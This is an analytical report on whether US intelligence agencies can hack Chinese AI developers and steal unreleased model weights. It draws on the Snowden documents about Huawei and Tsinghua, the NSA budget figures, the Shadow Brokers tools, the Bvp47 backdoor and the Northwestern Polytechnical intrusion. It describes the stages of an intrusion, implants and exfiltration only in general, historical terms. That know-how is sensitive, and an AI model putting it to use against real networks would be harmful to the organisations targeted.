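# US signals intelligence and cyber operations against Chinese AI developers: what the evidence shows

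## The question and the terms needed to judge it

US intelligence agencies spy on China electronically, and China is home to the AI companies that come closest to matching the leading American ones. Whether the agencies can break into those companies' networks, and whether they could steal a working copy of an unreleased model, has received far less attention than the risk of Chinese spies stealing from American labs. Neither government has given a full public answer. The available evidence is scattered across leaked documents, hacking tools that outsiders have matched to the leaks, accusations by Chinese agencies, findings by security companies and remarks by officials. Judging it requires knowing who does the spying and what an AI company has that is worth stealing.

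### The agencies and how they work

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US agency responsible for signals intelligence, or SIGINT. NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* defines this as intelligence from the electronic signals and systems that foreign targets use. The definition covers both intercepting messages in transit, by tapping a cable or listening to a satellite link, and breaking into the computers where data is stored. Breaking in probably matters more for AI companies, since their most valuable files mostly stay on storage inside data centres.

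An intrusion has stages. The intruder gains a foothold in a network, perhaps with a stolen password or through a software flaw, and installs hidden software, called an implant, to keep that access. The most useful flaws are zero-days, which attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them or has fixed them. The intruder then works across the network to the machines that hold the data they want and transfers the data out, which is called exfiltration. Any stage can fail after the earlier ones succeed, so evidence of a foothold does not show that the intruder took any data.

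The NSA says it gathers information only on international terrorists and on foreign powers, organisations or persons, and that it does so in response to formal requests from other parts of the government. An AI developer registered in Hangzhou or Beijing is plainly a foreign organisation, so the NSA's mandate allows collection on it if another part of the government requests it. If the developer has a subsidiary incorporated in the United States, US rules treat that subsidiary as a "U.S. person" and allow collection on it only under special procedures.

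Tailored Access Operations (TAO) is the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks. It dates from the early 1990s, builds tools for particular targets, and helped create Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The NSA dropped the name about ten years ago and restored it in the summer of 2026, as Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*. The agency is also undergoing a larger reorganisation, which will regroup it around five centres, including one for China and one for artificial intelligence, according to unnamed sources cited in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). The plan shows where the NSA's leaders want effort to go, but it isn't evidence of access to any company. The AI centre may have as much to do with the NSA's own use of AI as with anyone else's.

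U.S. Cyber Command is a military body that defends the armed forces' networks, helps protect the country from cyberattack and supports commanders with its own operations, including offensive ones. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, ordered its creation in 2009. Its commander also directs the NSA, an arrangement that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes as "dual-hatted". General Joshua Rudd, who now holds both posts, told senators in his *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that the two bodies complement each other and that the joint command speeds up decisions. Because the two bodies work so closely, a victim who correctly traces an intrusion to the United States may still not know whether the intruders came to copy files or to prepare sabotage.

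Rudd has also said the command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The command both defends and attacks networks, so the total does not show how many missions involved China, let alone an AI company.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) mainly recruits human sources, but it also employs hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice described the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence as a unit that conducts offensive cyber operations, including espionage, when it announced the 40-year sentence of Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer who stole and exposed classified material. Human sources matter too, because an engineer who already has permission to open a file may be able to copy it without anyone breaking in.

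The NSA also receives intelligence from allies through the Five Eyes, an alliance with the signals intelligence agencies of the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022) traces the alliance to the UKUSA Agreement. The British magazine Prospect reported that the partners share signals intelligence automatically and in real time. The US government could therefore hold material from a Chinese company without any American having hacked the company. Political disputes have sometimes reduced such sharing, according to the Centre for International Policy Studies' *5 Myths About the Five Eyes*, which describes the disruptions under President Trump as bad for the alliance.

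### What a Chinese AI company has to steal

China's main AI developers fall roughly into large technology groups and younger specialists. The large groups include Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent (Hunyuan), Baidu (Ernie) and Huawei (Pangu), which also designs AI chips. The best-known specialists are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), known abroad as Z.ai, and MiniMax. The difference matters for espionage because a large group runs its own data centres and has a long-established security department, while a specialist may have a few hundred staff and rent part of its computing, so an intruder might reach its files through the provider.

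All these companies hold ordinary secrets such as budgets and release dates. They also hold code and engineering knowledge, including how they clean their data, how they keep thousands of chips working on one training run, and which experiments failed. A rival that obtained these could save time and avoid mistakes, but would still have to train its own model.

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model performs well. Anyone with a complete copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's consent and without paying for the training.

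Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the weights for anyone to download. The NSA can download these weights too, so it has no need to steal them. Theft makes sense only for unreleased weights, which a developer keeps private permanently or until release. Even firms known for open releases have some unreleased weights, if only in the weeks before a launch.

### Four claims

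Asking whether the United States can hack Chinese AI companies runs together at least four claims, each harder to achieve than the one before it:

1. US agencies get into well-defended Chinese technology organisations.
2. They get into AI developers.
3. They take code and engineering secrets there.
4. They take a complete, current set of unreleased weights.

If a Chinese developer finds an implant on an engineer's laptop and nobody doubts that it is American, claim 2 is proved. If network records show that the laptop's training code was sent to the intruder's server, claim 3 is proved too. The weights, however, are on storage that the laptop may not have permission to read, and they are far larger than anything an engineer sends in a normal working day. A partial copy is of little use because the model will not run properly with pieces missing, and even a complete copy may be of little use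 six months later if the company has trained something better by then.

The theft of weights from a developer's servers would show that someone had gained access to them, but even years of access to a company's email would not show that anyone had taken its weights. This limit is easy to forget when the evidence for claim 1 is vivid, as it is with the NSA operation against Huawei that leaked documents describe.

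In moving from claim 1 to claim 2, the main doubts are whether US agencies have chosen to target AI developers and whether any evidence of success has become public. The agencies' skill is less in doubt, because a young AI company may well be easier to break into than Huawei.

### Why the public record is thin

Attribution is the judgement that a particular state or group carried out an intrusion, together with the evidence for it. Investigators compare the intruder's software with earlier samples, look at the servers that controlled it and consider who would want the stolen data. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint US-Chinese study, points out that skilled intruders can obscure these clues by hiding behind other network addresses or using stolen credentials. States often withhold evidence that would expose their own secret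 capabilities, so readers frequently cannot check an accusation. The study adds that some governments rarely accuse anyone in public and that Washington does so inconsistently.

The NSA as a rule neither confirms nor denies particular operations. It will describe its work in general terms, as in *Mission & Combat Support*, which says the agency "enables computer network operations", and it will confirm a unit's new name. But it declined to comment even on a reunion of former TAO staff, which Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit*. Hundreds of former staff had joined a private chat group for the event, and even there they kept their stories vague. One joked that nobody had shared classified information because they all wanted to avoid jail. Such secrecy can last for decades. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the Five Eyes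 governments withheld the UKUSA Agreement itself from the public until 2005.

A company that finds an intruder may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors, and the Chinese state has a large say in which cases become public and when. Some victims never discover the intrusion. Matishak writes that TAO often leaves behind software that collects data for months or even years.

The public record is lopsided. Victims can report only the intrusions they catch, which tend to be the clumsier ones. Leaked documents give an inside view, but only of the years before the leak. An absence of reports is weak evidence either way, because the public record could look much the same whether US agencies had copied several unreleased Chinese models or had never tried.

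### What depends on the answer

If the United States and China can steal each other's best AI models, neither can rely on building better ones to stay ahead. If only one of them can, theft favours that country because it keeps its own advances and gets the other's too.

Some strategic arguments go further and depend on espionage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate the others, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everybody. To prevent either outcome, rivals would spy on the project and, if it looked threatening, sabotage it, first by covertly disrupting the training run and later, if necessary, by attacking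 power plants or data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to try to build superintelligence. Without espionage, rivals would not know when to act, and a state confident that nobody was watching would have much less to fear.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the watching is easy. To spy on AI projects at most companies, they write, takes only a zero-day in Slack, the office chat program, or in the iPhone. They give no case in support, and the example suits American offices better than Chinese ones, where domestic programs such as Feishu and DingTalk do Slack's job. (A flaw in one of those would presumably serve as well.)

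Hendrycks and colleagues also separate spying from the theft of weights. In their example of an escalation ladder, espionage against a developer's communications, staff devices and premises is the lowest rung, and stealing weights is one rung higher, alongside covert sabotage. Espionage might be enough for monitoring, since an agency that reads the engineers' messages may learn how far a project has got without obtaining the model. That would amount to claim 2 and perhaps some of claim 3.

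*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, disputes that the two countries can see each other well enough even for that. Part of its argument is that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because the leading firms have close ties to a government that they must assist on demand and that faces few limits on counter-intelligence at home. It calls security at Western laboratories "shockingly lax". If so, Beijing sees more than Washington does. The commentary grants the United States one advantage, which is that Chinese firms increasingly publish their models.

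Its main example is R1, the model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 and had built at much lower cost than comparable American systems. Policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and AI Frontiers suggests that R1 may have surprised the intelligence agencies too. Such surprise is weak evidence about whether the agencies had access to DeepSeek. They may have had none, but it may also be that nobody had asked them to look at a small company in Hangzhou, or that a warning never reached policymakers. The point about government ties is also not based on an examination of any laboratory's defences.

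The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers will see each other's progress clearly and recognise the threshold of superintelligence before a rival crosses it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics of the theory and held to its premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That premise is plausible, but it concerns what states would want to do, and whether they would have the access they need to do it is a separate question of fact.

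Spying to measure a rival's progress can look the same to the victim as spying to copy it, and AI Frontiers warns that this overlap could itself raise tensions. A Chinese developer that found an American implant in its network would have to consider that the intruders might be trying to steal its model weights, even if they wanted only the date of its next training run.

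## Leaked NSA documents on Huawei, Tsinghua University and Chinese telecoms

The strongest public evidence that US agencies can break into well-defended Chinese organisations comes from the NSA's own files. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, gave journalists in Hong Kong tens of thousands of classified documents. One of those journalists later described Hawaii as the NSA's main base for hacking into China, in Prospect's *Huawei, hacking and the stench of western hypocrisy*. That may help explain why Chinese targets appear in the leak so often.

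### The break-in at Huawei

Huawei makes routers and switches that carry phone calls and internet traffic. By 2014 it had about 150,000 employees and claimed that its equipment connected a third of the world's population. American officials suspected it of working for the Chinese army and had blocked several of its deals in the United States. In March 2014 two publications with access to Snowden's documents reported that the NSA had gained access to Huawei's network in an operation code-named Shotgiant.

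The New York Times and Der Spiegel give different start dates for the NSA's operation against Huawei. The Times' *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (2014) dates the start to 2007 and says TAO had found a way into the Shenzhen headquarters by 2010. Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014) puts the start at the beginning of 2009. Both may be right if the agency began with a small effort and expanded it later. That would fit the Times' statement that Shotgiant became "a major program" two years before a congressional report of October 2012.

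Huawei sent all its employees' email through a central office in Shenzhen, where the NSA had broken into the network. According to Der Spiegel, this let the agency read a large share of the company's email from January 2009 onwards, including messages from Ren Zhengfei, the founder and chief executive, and Sun Yafang, the chairwoman. The NSA may have broken in later than January 2009, because it reached the email archive, which would have held older messages. It also copied documents for training engineers and a list of 1,400 customers, and gained access to the closely guarded source code of individual products.

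According to an internal document quoted by Der Spiegel, the agency's access was good and it had "so much data that we don't know what to do with it", which implies that it was collecting more than its analysts could read. The New York Times found a note that the agency was collecting Ren's communications but that analysts feared they were missing many of them.

Huawei, one of the world's largest makers of network equipment, seems not to have noticed the intruders in its headquarters' network until newspapers reported them. Huawei had not known that the NSA was targeting it, according to William Plummer, one of its senior executives in the United States, though a company in its position might say that anyway.

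The NSA's method of getting in is not public, because The New York Times withheld the technical details at the Obama administration's request. The Washington Times (2021) later cited an anonymous person familiar with the operation, who said that Huawei had copied router software from its American competitor Cisco and that the NSA already knew how to break into that software. This account depends on one person's word, and it would explain access to Huawei equipment in customers' networks better than access to the headquarters. The same article says Snowden's leaks ended the operation. That is plausible because Huawei would have searched its network once the story was out, but Prospect reports that the US and British agencies have since replaced the programmes he exposed with smarter ones.

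### What the agency wanted

Some of the NSA's slides on Huawei are public, in a poor scan. *Huawei Powerpoint Slides*, from a 2010 NSA briefing, lists the agency's goals. One was to find out whether Huawei was collecting signals intelligence for the Chinese state. The analysts also hoped to learn about the government's plans from the company's.

The NSA also wanted to understand Huawei's equipment well enough to enter foreign phone and computer networks that ran on it, either to spy or, if the president ordered it, to attack. Many of the agency's targets communicated over Huawei products, and the briefing lists Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Kenya and Cuba as priorities. IEEE Spectrum describes a leaked NSA catalogue which shows that the agency already had software back doors for certain Huawei routers and firewalls by 2008.

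The stolen source code probably served this goal. John Bumgarner, of the research institute US Cyber Consequences Unit, told IEEE Spectrum that the NSA would have searched the code for back doors that Huawei had planted and for unknown flaws that the agency could exploit. emptywheel's *How the NSA Deals with a Threat to Its Backbone Hegemony* (2014) suggests that the NSA also wanted to stop Huawei taking more business from Cisco. The documents do express worry about Huawei's growth, but they tie that worry to surveillance, because every network that switched from Western to Chinese equipment could become harder for the NSA to read. No published document shows the agency passing Huawei's code to a competitor, and the White House denied giving such intelligence to US companies.

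Two items on the list of goals matter more for AI developers than anything about routers. The slides list research and development facilities among the gaps in the NSA's intelligence, even though in 2010 the agency had the chief executive's email or was about to get it. The agency also planned to document its methods for later use against other "non-partnerable" companies, presumably those that would never agree to cooperate with it. Any large Chinese AI developer would fit that description. The plan shows that the NSA expected to run similar operations again, but it dates from more than a decade before DeepSeek existed.

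Der Spiegel reports that the White House intelligence coordinator and the FBI took part in the decision to target Huawei. One document describes the threat from Huawei as "unique". According to another, the intelligence agencies were badly organised to deal with a company that raised economic, military, counter-intelligence and telecoms questions all at once. A leading AI developer raises a similar mix of questions today.

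### Whether Huawei served the army

The New York Times found no answer in the documents to the question that American officials cared about most. The 2012 congressional report urged the government to block Huawei's acquisitions and mergers in the United States, but cited no evidence confirming the suspicions about the company. The blog emptywheel points out that by 2010 the NSA had been working on Huawei for three years and still had no proof.

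Another NSA briefing, apparently from about the same time, goes further. *PRC Information Warfare & Huawei*, which The Intercept published in 2019, lists "affiliations" between Huawei and the army, the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security. It also mentions "indications" that the government might use Huawei's market position for its own spying. The slides give no evidence for either statement.

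Plummer drew the opposite conclusion, saying that if the NSA had really spied on Huawei, it must know the company was independent and should say so publicly. That doesn't follow, because nobody has published what the analysts eventually concluded. They may have found nothing, found something after 2010, or never finished reading the emails.

### Hong Kong, the mobile operators and Tsinghua

Snowden had made broader claims about China nine months before the Huawei reports, in interviews with the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post. Lam (2013), in *US spy net targets Hong Kong, Edward Snowden reveals to SCMP*, reported that NSA intrusions into computers in Hong Kong and mainland China went back to 2009. The targets included the Chinese University of Hong Kong, public officials, businesses and students. Snowden believed that the agency had conducted more than 61,000 hacking operations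 worldwide, with hundreds of targets in Hong Kong and mainland China.

The newspaper called his documents unverified and said none of them contained information about Chinese military systems. The Register's *PRISM snitch claims NSA hacked Chinese targets since 2009* noted at the time that the newspaper's article did not explain what level of access the attacks had given the NSA.

About ten days later, the South China Morning Post's *Snowden reveals more US cyberspying details* reported that the documents listed the internet addresses of particular computers, the dates of the attacks and whether the NSA was still monitoring each machine. Snowden also said that the agency had hacked Chinese mobile phone companies and taken millions of text messages. He said it had broken into computers at the Hong Kong headquarters of Pacnet, which owned more than 46,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, including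 undersea cable.

A different leaked document, from April 2013, supports the claim about mobile operators. Citing the document, The New York Times reports that the NSA had cracked two of China's biggest mobile networks and could use them to track important military units. The agency could thus learn about the Chinese army without entering an army computer, because soldiers carry phones that connect to civilian networks. The same indirect approach could work on an AI company, whose engineers also carry phones and whose suppliers and landlords have their own networks.

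The disclosure most closely related to AI concerns Tsinghua University, one of China's leading centres of science and engineering. The AI developer Zhipu later grew out of one of its laboratories. Lam reports in *NSA targeted China's Tsinghua University in extensive hacking attacks, says Snowden* that the NSA hacked at least 63 computers and servers there on a single day in January 2013. Snowden argued that the documents proved this because they contained both internal and external internet addresses for the machines, which he said could only have been obtained by hacking the computers or having physical access to them.

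His argument is good but not conclusive. Internal addresses sometimes leak in email headers, for instance, where an agency that taps cables could read them. Such leaks would less easily explain a dated list that also recorded which machines were still under surveillance, if the newspaper described the list correctly.

An unnamed official in Tsinghua's information department told the Beijing Youth Daily, a newspaper backed by the Communist Party, that "reports that Tsinghua was hacked into are inaccurate". A Reuters report of the denial, carried by VOA, added that the university had not replied to questions. The official gave no reasons, and universities seldom like to admit that they have been hacked. The Chinese foreign ministry acted as if the story were true. It expressed "grave concern" and raised the matter with Washington. When reporters asked why the United States would target Tsinghua,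 it told them to ask whoever had carried out the attacks. Snowden's list seems better evidence than the denial, even though the public has never seen it.

### Research or the backbone

The Tsinghua disclosure may reflect NSA interest in a network hosted on the campus, rather than an early case of spying on Chinese computer science. The China Education and Research Network, or CERNET, is one of the country's six main backbone networks, the high-capacity lines and routers that carry traffic between smaller networks. It connected more than 2,000 universities and research institutes in 160 cities, so an intruder who controlled its routers could monitor traffic from far more than Tsinghua.

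Snowden told Lam that the NSA's general method was to hack network backbones, because they give access to the communications of hundreds of thousands of computers without breaking into each one. The other targets he named fit this pattern. Pacnet owned cables, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong routed all internet traffic in and out of the city, according to Dawn. The South China Morning Post's second report also said the attacks were aimed at "network backbones at Tsinghua".

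The research explanation is also plausible. Duncan Clark, who ran a technology consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters he was not surprised to see Tsinghua on the list, given its research and the number of future leaders it educates. A target of 63 computers and servers also seems broader than a few routers, although an intruder might need the administrators' machines to control a network of that size.

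The backbone is the more likely target. If so, the disclosure is weak evidence that the NSA wanted any laboratory's work in 2013. But it does suggest that the agency could have looked at much of Chinese academic research if asked, because the researchers' traffic ran over the same lines.

### The size of the effort

The leaked documents also include parts of the US intelligence budget, which give a rough idea of how many machines the agencies had broken into. *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show* (Gellman and Nakashima, 2013) took its headline figure from the budget. The figure excludes ordinary spying, because US agencies define an offensive operation as one meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or computers. Nearly three-quarters of the 231 operations were against top-priority targets, which former officials say include China, Russia,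 Iran and North Korea. The budget does not show how many were against China.

The espionage figures come from the GENIE project, which pays for TAO's work inside foreign computers. NSA's *Computer Network Operations GENIE* requests $651.7 million for the 2013 budget year, including $25.1 million to buy software flaws covertly from private sellers. GENIE had 21,252 implants available in 2008 and 68,975 machines with active implants in 2011. It planned to have at least 85,000 by the end of 2013.

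Gellman and Nakashima report that GENIE made full use of only 8,448 of these implanted machines in 2011, about one in eight, because people had to operate them by hand and the project had a staff of 1,870. For 2013, the agency hoped to have 9,000 to 10,000 of its 85,000 to 96,000 points of access in active use, and to cite only 750 to 800, fewer than one in a hundred, in its intelligence reports.

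The others had not necessarily failed. An intelligence official compared some implants to a window that a burglar leaves unlocked to come back later. But the NSA could evidently gain a foothold in a Chinese company with little effort, while its skilled staff had limited time. The agency was already bringing in an automated system, code-named TURBINE, to manage millions of implants.

Snowden's figure of 61,000 "operations" is close to the number of implants, so he may have been counting machines. TAO counted its own operations very differently. Fox News' *German magazine claims NSA hacking unit uses powerful methods to obtain data* repeats figures that Der Spiegel found in internal documents: 258 targets in 89 countries in the mid-2000s, and 279 operations in 2010. One operation presumably covered many machines. None of these totals includes a separate number for China, so they don't show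 how much of the hacking was directed at it.

The budget lists China among the "most challenging targets", with Russia, Iran and North Korea. But in 2005 TAO apparently obtained a large store of information about China's own cyber-espionage, NZ Herald reported. That information should have been among the country's better-guarded secrets.

One technical item in the GENIE budget is directly relevant to stealing model weights. The NSA normally brought stolen data home through a chain of covert servers, and moving more data increased the risk that somebody would notice them. It therefore wanted to steer some of the data past its existing taps on communications lines and collect it there. The budget justifies this by the growing volume of data and the need to avoid exposing the servers. So the agency already saw large transfers as a problem in 2013, when it was mostly stealing messages and documents,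 and was paying for a solution.

### Agents and shipments

*Core Secrets* (Maass and Poitras, 2014) describes an NSA programme called TAREX, whose staff get physically close to a target's equipment or tamper with it before delivery. A 2012 guide lists Beijing as one of three foreign places where TAREX had a "forward-based" presence, but does not describe what the staff there were doing. A 2004 briefing mentions NSA personnel working under cover in connection with commercial companies. It does not specify whether the companies were American or foreign, or whether the personnel had jobs there or only visited.

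Tampering with deliveries worked well elsewhere. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* quotes an internal article from June 2010 that describes it as one of TAO's most productive methods, because it puts access points inside networks that are hard to enter. Staff diverted shipments of servers or routers to a secret location, installed implants, repacked the boxes and sent them on. In one case, they got into Syria's state telephone company this way and found that the altered device also gave them access to the national mobile network. According to Prospect, photographs in the leak appear to show NSA staff doing the same to Cisco equipment bound for China. Cisco said it knew nothing about it.

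The NSA used such methods for "isolated or complex networks". A developer that keeps its most valuable files on offline machines would therefore have to consider where those machines came from. None of the published documents describes such an operation against a Chinese company's research.

### How far to trust the documents

These files are very strong evidence of capability and intent. NSA staff wrote them for one another, so they had no reason to invent a break-in at Huawei to impress or mislead the public. The Obama administration also asked The New York Times to withhold technical details for reasons of national security, which suggests that the files are genuine. A later leak of NSA hacking tools supplied physical evidence that the documents lack.

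The leaked documents still need careful reading. Officials like to show successes in presentations and write budgets to get money, so the GENIE numbers for 2013 are promises to Congress, not results. Failures appear only in passing, as with Ren's missing messages and the gap around Huawei's research facilities. We don't know how many Chinese companies the NSA tried and failed to enter, so we can't calculate its success rate. Journalists also chose what to publish, and they picked the spectacular cases.

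The age of the documents is a bigger problem. Snowden took them in 2013, and a network from that time is a poor guide to the defences of a company founded ten years later. The US agencies will have changed too. The documents do show that the NSA had the people, the money and the willingness to spend years on a single Chinese company.

The choice of targets also limits what the documents can show about AI developers. Huawei, Pacnet and the mobile operators were attractive because other people's messages passed through their equipment. An AI developer is a different kind of target, although the difference may be shrinking. A popular chatbot receives many private messages from people around the world, some of whom will interest the NSA, and the agency could target the company for those messages alone, even if it had no interest in the company's models.

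### From source code to weights

The NSA's access to Huawei's source code is the closest parallel in the leaked documents to the theft of an AI model. The code was among the company's most valuable secrets, and the intruders had to go beyond the email system to reach it. The case is evidence that US agencies would target a Chinese company's technology as well as its correspondence.

Der Spiegel writes that the NSA copied the customer list, but it describes the agency only as "accessing" the source code, and only that of individual products. The NSA probably copied some of the code, since it would be of little use otherwise, but the report doesn't show that it took the complete code for even one product. It didn't need to, because a single file can contain a flaw that gives access to a router, whereas model weights are useful only as a whole.

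Weights are also much larger. The source code for a router might fill a few gigabytes, while the weights of the biggest Chinese open-weight models fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. Dozens of programmers need copies of source code on their own computers, which gives an intruder dozens of places to look. Far fewer people need a full copy of the weights, and a careful company can keep them on a small number of servers. (A careless one may leave copies all over its network, in which case this advantage disappears.)

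Stolen Huawei code could also stay useful to the NSA much longer than unreleased weights would, because telephone companies keep routers for years. The NSA could therefore take its time in Shenzhen, while a team sent to steal a new model would have to find the right files within months and move them out before the launch made the theft pointless.

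## Intrusions matched to leaked NSA tools

Snowden's documents describe the NSA's hacking tools but do not include them. In August 2016 someone published a large collection of the tools online, which let Chinese investigators compare them with hidden software they had found on Chinese computers. Two of the accusations that followed are detailed enough to test. One concerns what seems to be a government computer, and the other concerns a university known for defence research.

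### The Shadow Brokers leak

The leakers called themselves the Shadow Brokers and said the files belonged to the Equation Group, security companies' name for an extremely skilled intruder that most specialists believe is the NSA. On 13 August 2016 they posted links to two encrypted archives, according to Kaspersky's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in ‘ShadowBrokers’ dump connects them to Equation malware* (2016). They gave away the password to one archive and offered the other password at auction for a million bitcoins, which Symantec's *Equation* (2016) valued at about $576 million. Nobody paid, and they published the second password in April 2017.

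It is still unknown who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files. CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* mentions that they may have broken into a server the NSA used for its attacks, or that an NSA employee may have left the tools on someone else's computer by mistake.

The files are almost certainly genuine. Kaspersky's researchers found that more than 300 of them contained an unusual version of a common encryption method that they had seen only in Equation Group software. iTnews' *NSA group's leaked hacking tools are authentic* quotes their view that a forgery on that scale was highly unlikely. Some of the tool names also matched names in Snowden's documents, but Symantec pointed out that this proved nothing because the names were already public.

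The Intercept (2016) then found a match in a previously unpublished secret NSA manual from Snowden's collection. Under the manual, staff had to label their use of SECONDDATE, a program that diverts a victim's web browser to an NSA server, with a specific 16-character string. The same string appeared in 14 of the leaked files.

A victim that finds unfamiliar software can therefore check it against known NSA code. A match shows who wrote the software, but not who used it, because anyone could download the tools once they were public. Others soon used them. Computing's *Details of NSA-linked Bvp47 Linux backdoor shared by researchers* notes that leaked NSA tools played a part in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

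The date of the infection therefore matters most. NSA code that reached a Chinese computer in 2012 points to the NSA, but by 2018 almost anybody could have used the same code. Infections from the years just before the leak are harder to attribute, because whoever took the files could have used them before publishing them. Pangu Lab's *Bvp47 Top-tier Backdoor of US NSA Equation Group* (2022) dates the newest copy of SECONDDATE in the leak to October 2013, so the thieves may have had the tools for nearly three years.

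### The Bvp47 backdoor

The Chinese researchers behind Pangu Lab are best known for breaking the iPhone's security. They write that in 2013 they found a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an outsider control a machine, while examining a computer in "a key domestic department". SecurityWeek's *Chinese Researchers Detail Linux Backdoor of NSA-Linked Equation Group* takes the department to be a government body. The backdoor ran on Linux, hid its own files and could delete itself. It waited for a signal hidden in the first message of an internet connection, which security equipment rarely inspects. The researchers named it Bvp47, after a piece of text and a number in its code.

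The researchers got the backdoor to run but could not control it, because it accepted commands only from someone with a secret key. It used public-key encryption, which relies on a pair of keys. The backdoor contained one and its controllers kept the other, which nobody can work out from the first in any practical amount of time. The researchers found the missing key in the Shadow Brokers' files, inside a program for sending commands to backdoors. When they used that program on their sample, the backdoor activated and gave them access.

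A working key is about the strongest match possible between a backdoor and a leaked program, because it means that the same group made both. Similar code is weaker evidence, since it can result from copying or coincidence.

The key can't confirm where or when Pangu Lab found the backdoor, and the lab's account is the only source for the year and the "key department". The lab published in 2022, nine years after the reported discovery and about five years after the key became public. It also says that Bvp47 consists of parts that are in the leak, so somebody could have put such a program together in 2018.

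A report from Antiy, another Chinese security company, makes this account more believable. Antiy wrote in late 2016 that it had analysed the Equation Group's programs for Linux and similar systems years earlier, and had first described them at conferences in May and July 2016. Both talks took place before the Shadow Brokers appeared, so Chinese investigators evidently had some of this software before they could have downloaded it from the leak.

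Pangu Lab also describes a 2015 incident in which a customer's security system raised an alarm. A machine outside the network had activated a backdoor on the customer's mail server and was using it to reach a second, internal server. The traffic was encrypted, but the researchers saw signs that a fairly large amount of data had leaked. They do not identify the customer or say what the intruders took.

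The Shadow Brokers also leaked a list of machines that the NSA had apparently broken into, as Hackett (2016) reported that October in *NSA-Hacking ‘Shadow Brokers’ Reveal Spy-Penetrated Networks*. Pangu Lab counts 287 targets in 45 countries. Its tables show more than 40 machines in mainland China, with the second half of each address hidden. Three of them are in a range of addresses registered to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and three are in a range registered to Tsinghua University, which gives some support to Snowden's claim about Tsinghua. One group of Japanese addresses on the list served as a control point in the 2015 attack, so the NSA probably used many of the listed machines to attack others. A machine's presence on the list therefore does not show that the NSA wanted its contents.

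Western specialists were divided. *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation*, by the American security expert Bruce Schneier, describes the case without reservation as an NSA operation (Schneier, 2022). The cryptographer Matthew Green found the report confusing, according to iTnews' *Chinese researchers attribute 'top-tier' backdoor to NSA Equation Group*. The report does contain errors, such as Pangu Lab's claim that the 16-character string appears in 47 leaked files. The Intercept had counted 47 files with names related to SECONDDATE, but found the string in only 14. None of this affects the evidence from the key. Martijn Grooten, a security researcher, told Franceschi-Bicchierai, plausibly on both counts, that the NSA was capable of such an operation and that China would love to publicise it, "especially now".

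### The university in Xi'an

Northwestern Polytechnical University specialises in aircraft, spacecraft and marine technology. Hong Kong Free Press reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology funds it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022) describes it as a prominent defence research university. Any intelligence agency interested in Chinese weapons would have reason to collect intelligence on it.

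On 22 June 2022 the university announced that foreign hackers had sent its staff and students emails containing malware. *Cyberattack on Xi'an university traced to NSA in US* (Cui, 2022) reports that the emails posed as research reviews and invitations to academic events. Police in Xi'an said the next day that they had opened a case. According to Times Higher Education, the university spoke at that point only of an attempt to steal email and personal data, and said the emails had caused no massive leak.

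China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) and the security company Qihoo 360 went much further in a report of 5 September, accusing the NSA's TAO unit of a long intrusion into the university's network. Kankanews' *西北工业大学遭美国NSA网络攻击事件调查报告(之一)* (2022) gives the report in full. They published more of their evidence on 27 September. Baidu Baike's *关于西北军工高校发现美丽国 NSA 网络攻击* (2024) contains a copy of that text with some names altered.

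CVERC says the intruders first took over servers in countries near China, such as Japan and South Korea, to hide where they were coming from. They used 54 of these relays and proxies in 17 countries. They then broke into a server at the edge of the university's network and installed SECONDDATE on equipment there to divert people's browsers and infect their computers. They also planted a password-recording program on the machines administrators used to run the network. Other tools hid the intruders' files and removed their traces from the logs.

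CVERC blames the NSA for the whole affair, including the emails, but its evidence concerns only the network intrusion. Nothing in the September texts connects the emails to the people behind the intrusion.

The network intrusion also seems to be much older. CVERC replaces the last two digits of every year with crosses, but says that Rob Joyce headed TAO at the time and that he held the post from 2013 to 2017. The attackers' tools worked against Sun's Solaris system and Internet Explorer, which fits those years or earlier ones.

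The Council on Foreign Relations notes that some researchers found it odd that the NSA would use a tool that was more than ten years old and had leaked more than five years earlier. If the intrusion took place around 2014, the tool had not yet leaked and was not especially old. CVERC could have answered the objection by publishing the years.

### Forty-one tools

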